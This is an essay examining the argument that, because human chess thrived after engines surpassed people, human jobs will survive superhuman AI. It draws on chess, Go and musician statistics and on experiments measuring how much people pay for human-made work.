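# "People still watch human chess" as an argument that human roles will survive superhuman AI

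## The argument and the people who make it

In May 1997, IBM's chess supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov 3½–2½ in a six-game match in New York. No reigning champion had lost a match to a machine under tournament rules before, and ChessBase's *Kasparov on machine intelligence* (2026) credits the result with changing how the whole world saw artificial intelligence. People still play chess and watch others play it, although some had expected it to wither as a human pursuit.

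The chess argument is that because human chess has survived superhuman computers, people will keep their roles once AI surpasses them at most kinds of work. Heads of AI companies, economists, psychologists and journalists make this argument, but they don't all mean the same thing by it.

### How far ahead the machines are

Deep Blue used strategies that programmers had collected from grandmasters and coded by hand. Later chess programs learned in other ways. Demis Hassabis, whose company DeepMind built the self-taught program AlphaZero, described its training in an interview that ChessBase (2026) summarized. AlphaZero started with only the rules and played itself 100,000 times. Its makers trained a slightly better version on those games, then repeated the process. After some sixteen or seventeen rounds, it had gone from making random moves to playing better than any world champion. On the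 day Hassabis watched it learn, he, a strong player, could still just about compete with it at lunchtime, but by dinner no human could.

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, which go up when a player scores better than expected and down when the player scores worse. Only the difference between two ratings matters. If an opponent's rating is higher than yours by d points, your expected score per game is

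E = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, puts a beginner at around 1000, a strong club player at 1800 and Kasparov at 2795 when he lost. The highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. The best engines are above 3600. A gap of 718 points gives an expected score of about 1.6 percent, or roughly three draws and ninety-seven losses in a hundred games. By this yardstick Carlsen stands to the engines almost as a beginner stands to a strong club player.

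That figure is rough because engines earn their ratings against other engines. Serious matches between engines and top humans stopped after 2006, so hardly any games connect the two rating scales. Nobody doubts that engines are stronger, though, and they are still improving. Stockfish's developers measured a gain of up to 46 points for version 18 of the free engine over version 17.

### What the advocates say

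The argument predates ChatGPT. The economist Kenneth Rogoff made a version of it in late 2018, after Carlsen defended the world title against Fabiano Caruana in London. In *Why human chess still survives*, Rogoff set the match against the "angst about artificial intelligence and the future of work" and found "some hope" in it. Rogoff found the contest strikingly creative and human, two decades after computers had seemed about to kill the game.

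Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, discussed human chess with the podcaster Lex Fridman in March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4. They had already talked about programmers' fears for their jobs. According to The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4*, Altman recalled that someone, perhaps Kasparov, had declared chess finished after Deep Blue. But he said that "chess has never been more popular than it is right now" and that "we don't watch two AIs play each other". He then addressed the worry that no one will work by saying that people want status and drama, want to create and feel useful, and will find new ways to do so even at a vastly higher standard of living.

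Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, gave much the same answer at Davos in January 2026. In *Inside Google DeepMind’s AI Strategy*, Kantrowitz asked him whether everyone else would end up like the professional Go and StarCraft players whom DeepMind's systems had beaten and demoralized, now that similar models were starting to do office work. Hassabis replied that chess is more popular than ever and that "no one's interested in seeing computers playing computers". He said people want to see Carlsen play the other top humans, just as they still love the Olympic 100 metres although vehicles go much faster than Usain Bolt. "We enjoy human endeavor," he said, and he expects people to adapt again.

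Francisco (Quico) Toro had drawn a bolder lesson in 2023, in the online magazine Persuasion. He wrote that the new AI would do "to everything" what Deep Blue did to chess, and he thought this was good news on the whole. Today's grandmasters trained with engines from childhood and play better than any earlier generation. Toro expected that lawyers, doctors, engineers and novelists would likewise still be there in a generation, better at their work but unable to do it respectably without AI. He also acknowledged that older grandmasters had watched engines make redundant the expertise they had spent their lives acquiring.

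A week later his colleague Sam Kahn replied in Persuasion with *Our Deep Blue Obsolescence*. Kahn agreed that chess was the right place to look but drew the opposite conclusion. For him, the best part of tournament chess had been the argument after the game, when the players and any interested bystanders worked out what should have happened. At a recent tournament, his opponent typed their hard-fought draw into an engine while they queued for a sandwich, and the engine showed that the game had been full of blunders. Kahn also pointed to the suspicion of cheating in competitive play now. He thought chess had got better but was no longer fun, and he expected the same to happen to novels, songs and films.

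Both sides published new statements in the second half of 2026. In *How can humans prosper in the AI era?*, chess grandmaster Judit Polgar and Erno Rubik, the inventor of the cube, defended the pleasure of solving what machines solve faster (Polgar and Rubik, 2026). The fullest treatment came from an opponent of the argument, Olle Haggstrom, who is both a mathematician and a Swedish national chess master. In *On chess and mathematics*, written when AI models were solving famous open problems in mathematics, he concluded that mathematicians should not take comfort from how well chess has fared (Haggstrom, 2026).

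### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Machines came to play chess far better than any human.
2. Human chess thrived all the same.
3. It thrived because people value the human performance itself, and not only the quality of the moves.
4. People have the same preference about much other work.
5. So human roles will last when AI surpasses people at that work.

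The first two steps refute the idea that people stop doing a thing, or stop caring who does it, as soon as a machine does it better. That idea is a universal claim, so one clear counterexample, such as chess, is enough to disprove it. *Leave it to the Machines?* (2023), a Cardiff University post written by a philosopher around the time ChatGPT arrived, makes the more general point that it isn't redundant for humans to go on doing an activity just because an AI can do it.

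Kahn disputes the second step. He argues that the number of players is the wrong measure of whether an activity has thrived, though he doesn't deny that many people play. Haggstrom also misses the friendly post-mortem, which he says has become less common because players prefer to check the engine, but he finds over-the-board chess in excellent condition overall and cheating fairly well contained. On that evidence, Kahn has identified a real loss within a healthy game. Kahn's own account lends some support to step 3, since he says that his enjoyment begins only when the gadget is put away.

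The third step is only one possible explanation of why people watch human chess. Rogoff credited part of the game's success to computers, which had made chess a universal sport. If he is right, some of the popularity reflects cheap access and good training tools, and is weak evidence of a taste for human performance. The lack of an audience for engine games looks like better evidence, because viewers could watch stronger chess and choose not to. But engine games may bore people because they are impossible to follow or because they end in draws, a possibility that came up in Altman's talk with Fridman. A fairer test would be whether people watched an engine that played wild, intelligible chess.

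Still, step 3 seems mostly right to careful observers of the game. Haggstrom describes fans who want to see Hikaru Nakamura's face, and try to imagine his feelings, when Carlsen unexpectedly sacrifices a pawn. Stafford, a psychologist, argues that "sheer performance is not what gives something meaning." On this account, the championship matters to its audience because they know the players and value the effort behind the skill, and better engine play would not supply either.

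The argument therefore depends mostly on step 4. Its advocates cite sprinting, live music and novels, where the audience already wanted a person. Haggstrom objects that a great deal of work is different. Chess exists because people like to play and watch it, whereas society pays for mathematics mainly because it is useful elsewhere. People who cross a bridge want it to stand and don't much care whether a human did the calculations. The chess example doesn't show how much paid work is valued because a person does it and how much is valued mainly for its results.

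Hassabis himself pointed to another difference in the interview that ChessBase summarized, where he said that Deep Blue couldn't even play tic-tac-toe. Deep Blue surpassed people at only one activity, so they could still move into any other occupation. The chess argument is about systems that would surpass people at most of those occupations as well.

The chess argument is easily confused with the claim that humans and machines work better together than either does alone. The partnership claim requires the human to improve the result, so it fails wherever the machine alone does as well as the pair. The chess argument requires only that people want the human, even if the human makes the result worse. Altman has used both arguments. On Adam Grant's podcast in January 2025, he told a story in which humans and AI playing chess as a team beat AI, a form of the game that has since faded (reported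 in Dyos, 2025, *Sam Altman says the kid he’s expecting soon will never be smarter*). Toro's forecast also depends on partnership. His lawyer of 2050 is worth hiring because she gets more out of the AI than others do, and he offers no reason why a client would want her if the AI did better without her. Grandmasters don't face that problem, because the rules keep engines out of the game.

### Three different conclusions

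"Human roles will last" can mean that the activity survives, that some people still earn a living from it, or that human labor as a whole stays in demand. Each claim is much stronger than the one before. An activity can survive without customers if people enjoy doing it. People can earn a living from it only if an audience will pay. For human labor as a whole to stay in demand, people must be willing to pay for human work in much of what they buy, and that spending must support a large part of the current workforce.

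Huge numbers of people play chess, but Haggstrom reports a common estimate that only a double-digit number of players earn a decent income from prizes and appearance fees, with several thousand more getting by on a mixture of prizes, coaching and writing. Kasparov is among those who did well. In *A Machine Beat Me at Chess. I’m Still Rooting for AI* (2026), he calls himself the first knowledge worker of the AI era to lose a job to a machine. But he kept the world title until 2000, reached his peak rating two years after the machine beat him, and was still ranked first when he retired in 2005.

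Polgar and Rubik defend the first conclusion, that the experience of thinking, failing and discovering is worth keeping. Stafford starts from the fear that AI will steal jobs and tells readers not to panic, but he also reaches the first conclusion, that "meaningful human activities will stay meaningful". On jobs he says only that replacement will depend on choices people make collectively. Hassabis moves from jobs to meaning too, but more openly. Kantrowitz had asked about work, and after his remarks on chess Hassabis set the economics of jobs aside, leaving worries about income unanswered, and took up purpose and meaning. He thinks people will find new meaning, as they already do in art, extreme sports and polar exploration, which he describes as "not just for economic gain".

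Toro asserts the second conclusion, since the lawyers and doctors in his argument are working professionals, and Kahn grants that much. Toro doesn't say how many such professionals there will be, and he allows that machines may leave humans behind altogether in some fields.

Altman's remarks to Fridman fall between the first and second conclusions, because a person can find status and usefulness with or without a wage. He came closer to the third in 2025, when he told Grant that "we always find new jobs", but he supported that claim with the record of earlier technologies, not with chess. Rogoff's "some hope" is also about the future of work, but the phrase is too vague to treat as a forecast of total employment. None of these statements establishes lasting demand for human labor in general from chess alone. Economists such as Adam Ozimek and Alex Imas have tried to supply the missing step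 with evidence and theory about what people buy.

Altman and Hassabis have an obvious stake in this argument. Both have led companies that build AI systems (Hassabis is now chief scientist of Google's parent, Alphabet), and a public that expects to keep its place in the world will be easier to sell to and less inclined to regulate. That is a reason to check their claims, but it doesn't make them false. Most can be checked without trusting either man, since anyone can find out whether people watch human chess. Rogoff, Toro and Stafford reached similar views without running an AI company. The two executives also don't only offer reassurance. In the same conversation with Fridman, Altman accepted that there is some chance of AI killing everyone, and Kasparov notes that in 2026 Altman seconded an appeal to slow development down by Dario Amodei, the head of the rival company Anthropic. Their stake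 is more useful for identifying what their answers may leave out. Both interviews moved from chess to human fulfilment, and neither man said who would pay for it.

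## What happened to chess, Go and other games after machines won

The rating list of FIDE, the world chess federation, had 24,085 names in July 1997, two months after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, according to the archive OlimpBase. By June 2025 it had 502,209, as Friedel reported in *Chess Statistics Today* (2025). Tournament chess clearly did not decline, but the twentyfold rise greatly overstates its growth.

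One reason is that FIDE lowered the minimum rating for its list. In 1997 a player needed about 2000, well above a strong club player's rating. FIDE lowered the minimum to 1800 in October 2001 and eventually to 1000 in August 2012, according to *A look at the Elo ratings in the year 2021* (Wolf, 2021). By 2021 around 120,000 of the 362,000 people on the list had ratings between 1000 and 1500.

The list also includes people who have stopped playing. FIDE normally calls players active if they have entered a rated tournament in the past twelve months. By that definition, Migla's *Rating analytics* found 172,848 active players and 179,386 inactive ones shortly before the pandemic. Figures in *FIDE Rating List* (2025), a post on the blog Chess for All Ages, show that the whole list grew by 37 percent between January 2020 and January 2025, but the number of active players grew by only about 12 percent.

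| FIDE list | Players | Active players | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1993 | 12,629 | – | OlimpBase |
| January 1997 | 22,742 | – | OlimpBase |
| January 2001 | 36,978 | – | OlimpBase |
| January 2020 | about 354,000 | about 173,000 | Chess for All Ages |
| January 2025 | about 486,000 | about 194,000 | Chess for All Ages |

The rating floor barely moved between January 1993 and January 2001, so growth in those years can be compared more fairly. The rating list grew by 80 percent in the four years before 1997 and by 63 percent in the four years after. FIDE had just lowered the floor in 1993, and the newly eligible players probably account for some of the earlier growth. Deep Blue's victory therefore didn't stop the growth of tournament chess or visibly speed it up.

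Wolf found that the number of stronger players, those rated above 2200, had stayed just under 21,000 since 2011. He suspects that underrated juniors pull down their opponents' ratings, so a flat count could hide some real growth.

Advocates often cite the growth of chess between 2009 and 2014. In Quartz's *Why the chess community actually grew when computers learned to play*, Tobi Lütke, the founder of the e-commerce company Shopify, wrote that the number of active professional players nearly doubled and open tournaments increased by 37 percent. These figures are now old, and the first is doubtful. FIDE lowered the minimum rating for its list in 2009 and again in 2012, which would have added players even if nobody new had taken up the game. "Professional" is also probably a mistake for "rated", since very few rated players make a living from chess.

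Online play has grown much faster. Chess.com, the largest site, had one million members in 2010, ten million in 2014 and 100 million in 2022, according to its page *Chess Stats*. By the end of March 2026 it had more than 252 million, according to the company's quarterly *The Board Report* (2026). Membership counts every account ever opened, so daily use is a better measure. In the quarter ending that March, an average of 9.7 million people used the site each day, 17.7 percent more than a year before. On one day in February, people played 23,035,551 games against each other on the site, according to Chess.com's *State of Chess* (2026).

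### Who watches

Hassabis exaggerated when he said that no one is interested in computers playing computers. The first stage of an engine championship's tenth season drew about 229,000 users over 24 days, 83 percent more than the season before, according to Chessdom's *TCEC Season 10 with record breaking viewership*. But human chess draws far bigger crowds. When Carlsen defended the world title in 2021, the online audience peaked at 613,000 simultaneous viewers and watched 12.6 million hours in all, according to Play Magnus Group's *Record Viewership for Chess as Magnus Carlsen Wins FIDE World Championship* (2021). That peak alone is higher than the engine stage's total over 24 days, though the two counts use different units and come from different years, so they don't give an exact ratio.

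ChessTech's *Most watched top game* (2021) reports that 1.25 million people watched Irene Sukandar, an Indonesian professional, play an amateur whom others had accused of cheating online. That is about twice the peak audience for the title match, and may make this much weaker game the most-watched chess broadcast of 2021. It supports the view that spectators come for the people and the story.

Audiences for chess have not kept growing as online play has. The 2023 title match, without Carlsen, drew a little over 11 million hours of viewing, according to Chessdom's *Gukesh vs Ding Liren to draw interest in the millions* (2024). When *Exploring the Surprising Rise of Chess Esports* appeared, the record for chess on the streaming site Twitch was still the 370,111 simultaneous viewers reached in 2021. The current title match, between Gukesh Dommaraju and Javokhir Sindarov in Geneva, arrived "without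 a whimper", according to IANS's *Quietly flows in World Championship clash as Gukesh defends title against Sindarov* (2026). Chess.com's news readership fell by 61.8 percent in the year to early 2026, while the number of people playing there rose. Human chess still has a large audience, but the claim that it is more popular than ever is better supported for playing than for watching.

### Who gets paid

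The prize fund in Geneva is $2.5 million. Under the match regulations of FIDE (2026), each player receives $200,000 for each win, and the two split the rest equally. If the match goes to a tie-break, the winner receives $1.3 million and the loser $1.2 million. The 2025 World Cup, a knockout tournament in Goa, had one of the richest prize funds in chess history at $2 million, according to The Bridge (2025), but 206 players competed for it. The average was about $9,700 each, before travel and coaching, and players who lose early in a knockout receive much less.

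Wolf thinks a player rated between 2600 and 2699 can make a living from chess for at least some years, "not getting rich but being independent". There were 86 players in that range in 2002 and 210 in 2021, so this small profession has grown as engines have improved. The grandmaster title doesn't secure a living. Friedel counted 524 grandmasters in 1993 and gives FIDE's current figure as 1,730 to 1,800, of whom perhaps 700 to 1,000 are active. Most grandmasters are therefore rated below Wolf's 2600 threshold.

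Coaches, writers and streamers are harder to count. Haggstrom's rough estimate is that several thousand people get by on a mixture of chess work. If that means five thousand, chess provides one modest living for about every two thousand people who use Chess.com on an average day. The number of participants has risen, but the number of paid roles has not risen nearly as much.

Engines also changed paid jobs in chess. Grandmasters used to be the final authority on who stood better in a game, but now they explain the engine's verdict. The Geneva broadcast still employs three strong players as commentators, but they work with an AI move predictor and estimates of each side's winning chances, according to ChessBase's *World-class commentary meets cutting-edge technology at Salesforce FIDE World Championship Match* (2026). Assistants who once searched for new opening ideas by hand now spend much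 of their time directing engines.

Coaching is more exposed, because a pupil may care more about improving than about having a human teacher. Chess.com says that a million users have taken up its new in-app coaches, which are named after real players. It plans to give every new user in India a coach named after the former world champion Viswanathan Anand. Anand could not teach them all himself, so the in-app coaches may provide lessons that nobody would have paid a human to give, but they may also take beginners away from human coaches. The usage figure doesn't distinguish between these two effects.

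Some of the new work exists only because engines do. Chess.com closed 148,623 accounts for fair-play violations in June 2026, including 18 that belonged to titled players, according to *Bears, Bullet, Brilliant* (2026). In Geneva, players pass a security check, may not bring a phone into the playing area, and must be accompanied by an arbiter if they leave the venue during a game. Human chess keeps its value partly because organizers spend money to keep machines out. Chess.com has 668 staff, about three times the number of players in Wolf's 2600 to 2699 range. Much of the employment growth seems to have come from running the game online rather than playing it.

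### Did machines cause the boom?

Lütke's title suggests that chess grew because computers learned to play it. The essayist Gwern Branwen rejects that explanation. He says interest jumped briefly with the publicity around Deep Blue, drifted for a decade, and rose strongly only with streaming and the Netflix series *The Queen's Gambit*, neither of which had much to do with engines. He adds that people cite chess because it did well, and that many other games machines have mastered would give them a different impression.

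He is largely right about the timing. The English Chess Federation (2025) had 12,814 players on its grading list in 2004/05 and 12,381 in 2011/12, so the number barely changed while engines were overtaking everyone. The surge came with the pandemic. Twitch viewers watched more than eight million hours of chess in May 2020, and the game's popularity there had grown sixfold since March, according to Front Office Sports' *Check, Mate*. *The Queen's Gambit* came out that autumn and reached 62 million Netflix accounts in its first four weeks. The chess writer vladchess, in *FIDE Ratings Revisited*, credits the revival to lockdowns, the series and streaming.

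Engines probably helped a little. A newcomer who can't judge a position can follow a bar on the screen that shows who is winning, and streams would be less engaging to watch without it. But the dates don't support the stronger claim that superhuman play caused the boom.

Advocates can reasonably reply that the chess argument only requires human chess to have survived the machines, whatever made it popular later. If people had cared only about the quality of the moves, a television series could not have led millions of them to play and watch an inferior version. Branwen's dates therefore weaken Lütke's causal claim, but not the claim that human chess survived. Branwen's complaint about selection is more serious, because one flourishing game may be weak evidence of what usually happens.

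### Go, shogi, checkers and backgammon

Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the strongest Go players in history, is the best-known player to quit after machines won. He lost 4–1 to DeepMind's AlphaGo in March 2016 and retired in November 2019, at 36. He told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became the best human player, there was an entity that could not be defeated. He later said he could no longer enjoy the game. Lee had also quarrelled with the Korean Go association, so the machine may not have been his only reason for retiring, but it was the one he stressed.

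Lee's retirement exposes a gap in the chess argument. The public still wanted to watch him, and he could have kept earning from Go, but he lost his sense that the work was worth doing. An audience's preference for humans doesn't protect against that. Other professionals adapted and study with engines every day. The Korean champion Shin Jin-seo's moves resemble a machine's so closely that his nickname puns on artificial intelligence.

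Participation in Go is a poor measure of AlphaGo's effect on the game. Japan's annual leisure survey showed the number of players falling by well over half between the early 1980s and 2015, so most of the decline there came before AlphaGo played Lee. In South Korea, Go has also struggled to attract young people, and Myongji University has moved to close its Go studies department. China and South Korea still have professional leagues, but good counts of ordinary players before and after 2016 are scarce.

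Shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, has fared more like chess since machines won. In 2017 the program Ponanza beat Amahiko Sato, who held the Meijin title, one of the game's most prestigious. The same year a teenage professional, Sota Fujii, won a record 29 games in a row and set off a national craze that brought in fans who watch shogi but hardly play it. Again the public cared more about a human star than about machines having pulled ahead.

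Checkers and backgammon are older cases, and neither game had anything like the later chess boom. In checkers, the program Chinook took the world title for matches between humans and machines in 1994, after the champion Marion Tinsley withdrew because of illness. In 2007 its developers proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. In backgammon, IBM's TD-Gammon reached roughly the level of the best humans in the early 1990s. People still hold championships in both games, and backgammon players use engines to measure their errors.

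Branwen is therefore right that chess has done unusually well. But his comparison cases don't show that machines end human competition. All four games kept it, and their popularity seems to have depended more on stars, fashion and the age of their players than on the strength of software. This suggests that established games normally survive, but gives no reason to expect them to grow.

### When the human partner stopped helping

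For some years, chess also seemed to show that people could still do useful work alongside machines. In 1998 Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which each player consults an engine during the game. He drew his first such match 3–3 with Veselin Topalov, whom he had beaten 4–0 without computers a month earlier. Because both players had engines, his superior calculation no longer gave him much of an advantage.

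In 2005 an online "freestyle" tournament let teams combine any number of people and computers. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a good method of working with machines could beat a strong player with a worse method. People who expected humans and AI to do best as partners liked to cite the story, and Lütke still wrote in Quartz that even the best engines would lose to a human working with a machine.

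That stopped being true as engines improved. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, separate two effects that the story runs together. Let P(H) be the performance of the human alone, P(A) that of the machine alone, and P(H+A) that of the pair. Then

augmentation = P(H+A) − P(H),

synergy = P(H+A) − max{P(H), P(A)}.

Augmentation means that the human and machine together do better than the human alone. Synergy means that they do better than either would alone, which is the only case where the human adds anything to a stronger machine. Suppose we measure performance by expected score against an engine rated 3600. Carlsen alone would score about 0.016, and a second engine of equal strength would score 0.5. If Carlsen worked with the second engine and sometimes overruled it wrongly, the pair might score 0.48. Augmentation would then be 0.464, because Carlsen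 would score far better than alone, but synergy would be −0.02, because the engine would score better without him.

According to Ciancarini and Pareschi, this happens because a person working with a much stronger machine has far more chances to spoil its choice than to improve it. Schneier on Security's *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World* (2025) describes the same sequence, in which the human was best at first, then the human-machine pair, and now "the best computer simply wins". The essay predicts that many other fact-based tasks will also go through a period when the pair is best.

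The human contribution faded gradually. Ciancarini and Pareschi cite research on tournaments in which ordinary chess skill came to matter less, while skill at choosing, configuring and tuning engines came to matter more. They see this as a moving boundary, with people finding new ways to add value at a higher level. But that work lasts only until software can select and tune engines just as well.

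Unlike Carlsen's, Cramton and Stephen's role depended on usefulness, and better engines could take it away without any change in what people wanted.

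## Which other work people want done by humans

Gwern Branwen thinks chess is an unrepresentative game, and he also objects to reasoning from any game to the economy. An engine's skill at chess has no effect outside the game, so people lose nothing by ignoring it. He asks why lawyers' work should go the way of chess streaming. He imagines millions of people watching the chess streamer Nakamura play "bullet briefs" with a superhuman legal program, and asks how many of today's lawyers such a show would support.

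Unlike a chess audience, which wants to see two people compete, a client in a lawsuit wants to win. If the other side's AI writes better briefs, a client who insists on an unaided human lawyer will probably lose, and the other side won't be disqualified for using AI as a chess player would be. The law reserves some tasks for licensed humans, but legislators can change those rules, and the rules have little to do with what clients enjoy.

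Chess audiences want to watch humans play, while a client with a lawsuit uses a human lawyer to get a result. The economist Philip Trammell calls the chess kind a human-intrinsic good, one that counts as what the buyer wants only if a human provides it. A better machine gives the client a strong reason to switch, but gives the buyer of a human-intrinsic good none.

Many purchases contain some of each. Armin Granulo, Christoph Fuchs and Stefano Puntoni found this with glasses, in a 2021 paper that Knowledge at Wharton describes. When the cost was equal, participants preferred machine-made lenses, which they expected to be more uniform, but overwhelmingly preferred frames made by people, because they wanted their glasses to look unusual. The researchers also asked about tattoos, promising that a robot's work would be identical to a human's. Participants leaned towards a human for both applying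 and removing a tattoo, but were much more open to a robot for the removal. Puntoni argues that people want human work when a purchase expresses something about them, and care much less when it only has to function.

### Pianists, waiters and watchmakers

Adam Ozimek looks for the same preference in jobs that machines could have taken long ago. His main example, in the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, is the player piano, which Edwin Votey invented in 1895. Someone had to pump the pedals, but that person didn't need to know how to play. Hotels and bars still hire pianists, and hardly anyone uses a player piano. Recordings were a much stronger competitor, yet bars still pay bad bands to perform when customers could listen to Johnny Cash almost for free. More than 200,000 people in the United States work as musicians or composers, the highest number since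 at least 1850.

A reader replied under the essay that the population had grown much faster, leaving about half as many musicians per head as in 1900. This claim can be checked against historical tables from the US Census Bureau. The rates below are the Bureau's counts divided by the population in each census year.

| Year | Musicians and music teachers | Per 100,000 people (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
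| 1900 | 92,000 | 120 |
| 1910 | 139,000 | 150 |
| 1920 | 130,000 | 125 |
| 1930 | 165,000 | 135 |
| 1940 | 167,000 | 125 |
| 1950 | 166,000 | 110 |
| 1960 | 198,000 | 110 |

Ozimek's 200,000 comes to about 60 per 100,000 today, half the rate of 1900. Other counts give a smaller fall. The Labor Department counted 269,400 musicians, singers, composers and directors in 2010, or one for every 1,146 people (about 87 per 100,000), according to Guitar World's *Nearly 1 In 1,000 Americans Is a Working Musician*. These figures aren't exactly comparable. The old ones include music teachers, which makes the decline look too large. But the 1900 enumerators recorded only each person's main occupation, as the US Census Bureau's *Report on Occupations* explains, so they missed people such as clerks who played dances at weekends, which makes the decline look too small. The reader was right that the rate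 fell, and may have been right that it halved.

The table also gives Ozimek's argument some support. After six decades of records, radio and then television, the rate in 1960 was only slightly below that of 1900. Live music survived, although recordings must have supplied nearly all the growth in listening. But musicians' pay is low. Data USA's *Musicians and singers* puts their average pay in 2024 at $39,480, against $69,878 for all workers.

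The musicians who accompanied silent films did much worse. After *The Jazz Singer* in 1927, they spent hundreds of thousands of dollars campaigning against "canned music", and lost. Their audience had come for the film, and cinemas no longer needed them once a soundtrack could accompany it. We can't tell from the census how many cinema players found other jobs, because its totals for 1930 and 1940, which show no collapse, include people in the occupation who were out of work. Ozimek himself cites these musicians as a case where automation won, along with furniture, which is now nearly all mass-produced, although craft fairs survive.

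Ozimek's evidence that customers want human waiters is weaker than it looks. The restaurant chain Chili's introduced tablets for ordering and paying in 2013, and the United States still has 1.9 million waiters. Government forecasters expect their number to fall by 1 percent over a decade. Ozimek concludes that the job has been "fully automated" on paper and that customers want the waiter anyway. But a tablet can't carry plates, clear a table or replace a cold soup. Restaurants would need waiters for those tasks even if no customer cared about being served by a person. Expensive restaurants are better evidence, because they add staff for services few diners need, such as pulling out chairs and advising on cheese. Ozimek also cites the 67,500 travel agents who remain, but gives no figure from before online booking, so we can't tell how many the websites replaced.

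Starbucks comes closer to a real test, because it tried automation and then retreated. Imas recounts in *What will be scarce?* that the company had cut staff and automated its stores to save money, decided this was a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per store. Its chief executive credited handwritten notes on cups and better seats with persuading customers to stay. Imas, whom Google DeepMind has since hired as its director of AGI economics, sees the case as a sign of what he calls the relational sector, where part of the value of what is sold comes from the person providing it. He also places teachers, nurses, therapists, childcare workers, clergy and guides in this sector. But Starbucks changed several things at once, and some customers may have stayed for the better seats rather than the human service.

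Swiss watchmaking shows how a taste for craft can save an industry and still leave it smaller. The industry employed about 90,000 people in 1970. Then came cheap quartz watches that kept better time than any mechanical watch, and by the mid-1980s little more than 30,000 jobs were left. The Swiss recovered by selling mechanical watches as luxuries, despite their having no practical advantage, and the industry now employs around 65,000 people. That is still over a quarter fewer than in 1970, even though the world has become far richer, and many of the remaining jobs depend on brand names and factory machinery as much as on handwork.

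Domestic service is a less encouraging precedent. According to the Census Bureau, 29 percent of American women in the labor force were private household workers in 1900, but only 4 percent were in 1970. Appliances took over part of the work, and better jobs drew women away from the rest. Wealthy families may have liked being served as much as ever, but most households managed without servants once human labor became expensive and machines could do the laundry.

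### Experiments on the human premium

These histories don't easily show whether people preferred humans or the machines fell short. Researchers can separate the two in an experiment by showing everyone the same work and changing only who they believe made it. Any extra amount people will pay because they think a human made or did it is a human premium.

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, ran such a test with real money. They gave 654 Americans a short story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half the participants believed Brown had written it, and the other half learned that ChatGPT had. Abel and Johnson stopped the story midway and asked how much of a fifty-cent bonus each reader would give up to see the ending, and how many minutes of typing they would do for it. They drew a price at random and charged it only to readers who had offered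 at least that much, so nobody could gain by misstating what the ending was worth to them.

Readers who knew that AI wrote the story rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower on an index of quality. But the average amount they offered to pay differed by only 0.2 cents, about 1 percent, and they were willing to work for almost as long. Even among the 37 percent of participants who said they would pay more for human writing, offers did not differ significantly. This is evidence against relying on surveys of what people say they value. It doesn't settle how people buy books, because the stakes were pennies and someone halfway through a story mostly wants to know how it ends.

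Other experiments have found a large premium. In one, reported by Columbia Business School, participants valued AI-labeled art 62 percent less than art labeled as human-made. But the human label raised a work's value only when AI-labeled art appeared alongside it. That may help explain why Abel and Johnson found so little premium, because each of their readers saw only one story with one author. If so, the premium depends on how shops and websites present the choice.

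Whether people want music made by humans seems to depend on the genre. *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment that varied both who had made a song and whether listeners knew. On average, listeners said they were more likely to replay the AI songs than the human ones. Disclosure reduced both their wish to hear a song again and what they would pay for it, but mainly among pop listeners. In an earlier experiment with electronic dance music, the AI label had done no harm. Perhaps the singer's story matters more to pop fans than to dance music fans, who mainly want a good beat.

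Imas and Graelin Mandel tested whether being the only owner of something is worth more when a human made it. People bid for physical art prints whose descriptions varied in how much AI had contributed. Being the only copy added 44 percent to the value of human-made work and 21 percent to that of AI-generated work. These figures don't give the total human premium, which also depends on how the two kinds compare when copies are plentiful. Imas's interpretation is that people think of anything involving AI as reproducible, however few copies the seller promises. The Irish Times reported in 2026 that the study also found "trace amounts" of AI were enough to devalue a print substantially. The extra value that exclusivity gives human work would be small for ordinary goods, which nobody buys to be exclusive.

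Care and comfort matter more for employment than art does, because many more people work in them. Rubin, Li and colleagues ran nine studies with 6,282 participants for *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025). They had AI write replies to people's accounts of emotional situations and labeled each reply as human or AI. Participants found the same kind of reply more empathic and supportive when they thought it came from a person, but this preference was weaker if they suspected that the person had used AI. Some said they would wait days or weeks for a human answer instead of taking an immediate one from a chatbot, according to Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*.

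The preference was milder when people could choose for themselves. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) asked participants to imagine painful situations, such as arriving to find that their father had died, and to pick a card from a deck marked "human" or one marked "AI". The labels were accurate. Across three studies with 152, 196 and 195 participants, people picked the human deck 57, 58 and 62 percent of the time. Yet they rated the AI's replies higher, by more than 0.8 points on a seven-point scale in the first two studies and by about 0.2 points in the third, where the human replies had been selected for quality and some were by trained crisis responders.

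So people wanted a human even though they found the machine's words more comforting, and the chess argument depends on that kind of preference. But they still chose the AI about four times in ten, even though the human reply cost nothing extra. Few of these experiments test a price difference close to the one between a therapist, who charges by the hour, and a chatbot, which costs almost nothing. That difference could matter more than the preference.

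### Labels in the laboratory and in the market

Participants in a labeled experiment are also told who made each work and have no reason to doubt it, while buyers in a market often lack such reliable information. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analyzed an online test without labels, in which 11,123 people judged whether each of fifty pictures was human-made or AI-generated and could then name a favorite. The median participant got 60 percent right. After allowing for differences between pictures and between people, participants were 22 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made if it was their favorite. This held for AI pictures as much as for human ones. Among those most hostile to AI art, 47 percent chose an AI-made favorite, and many of them believed that a person had made it.

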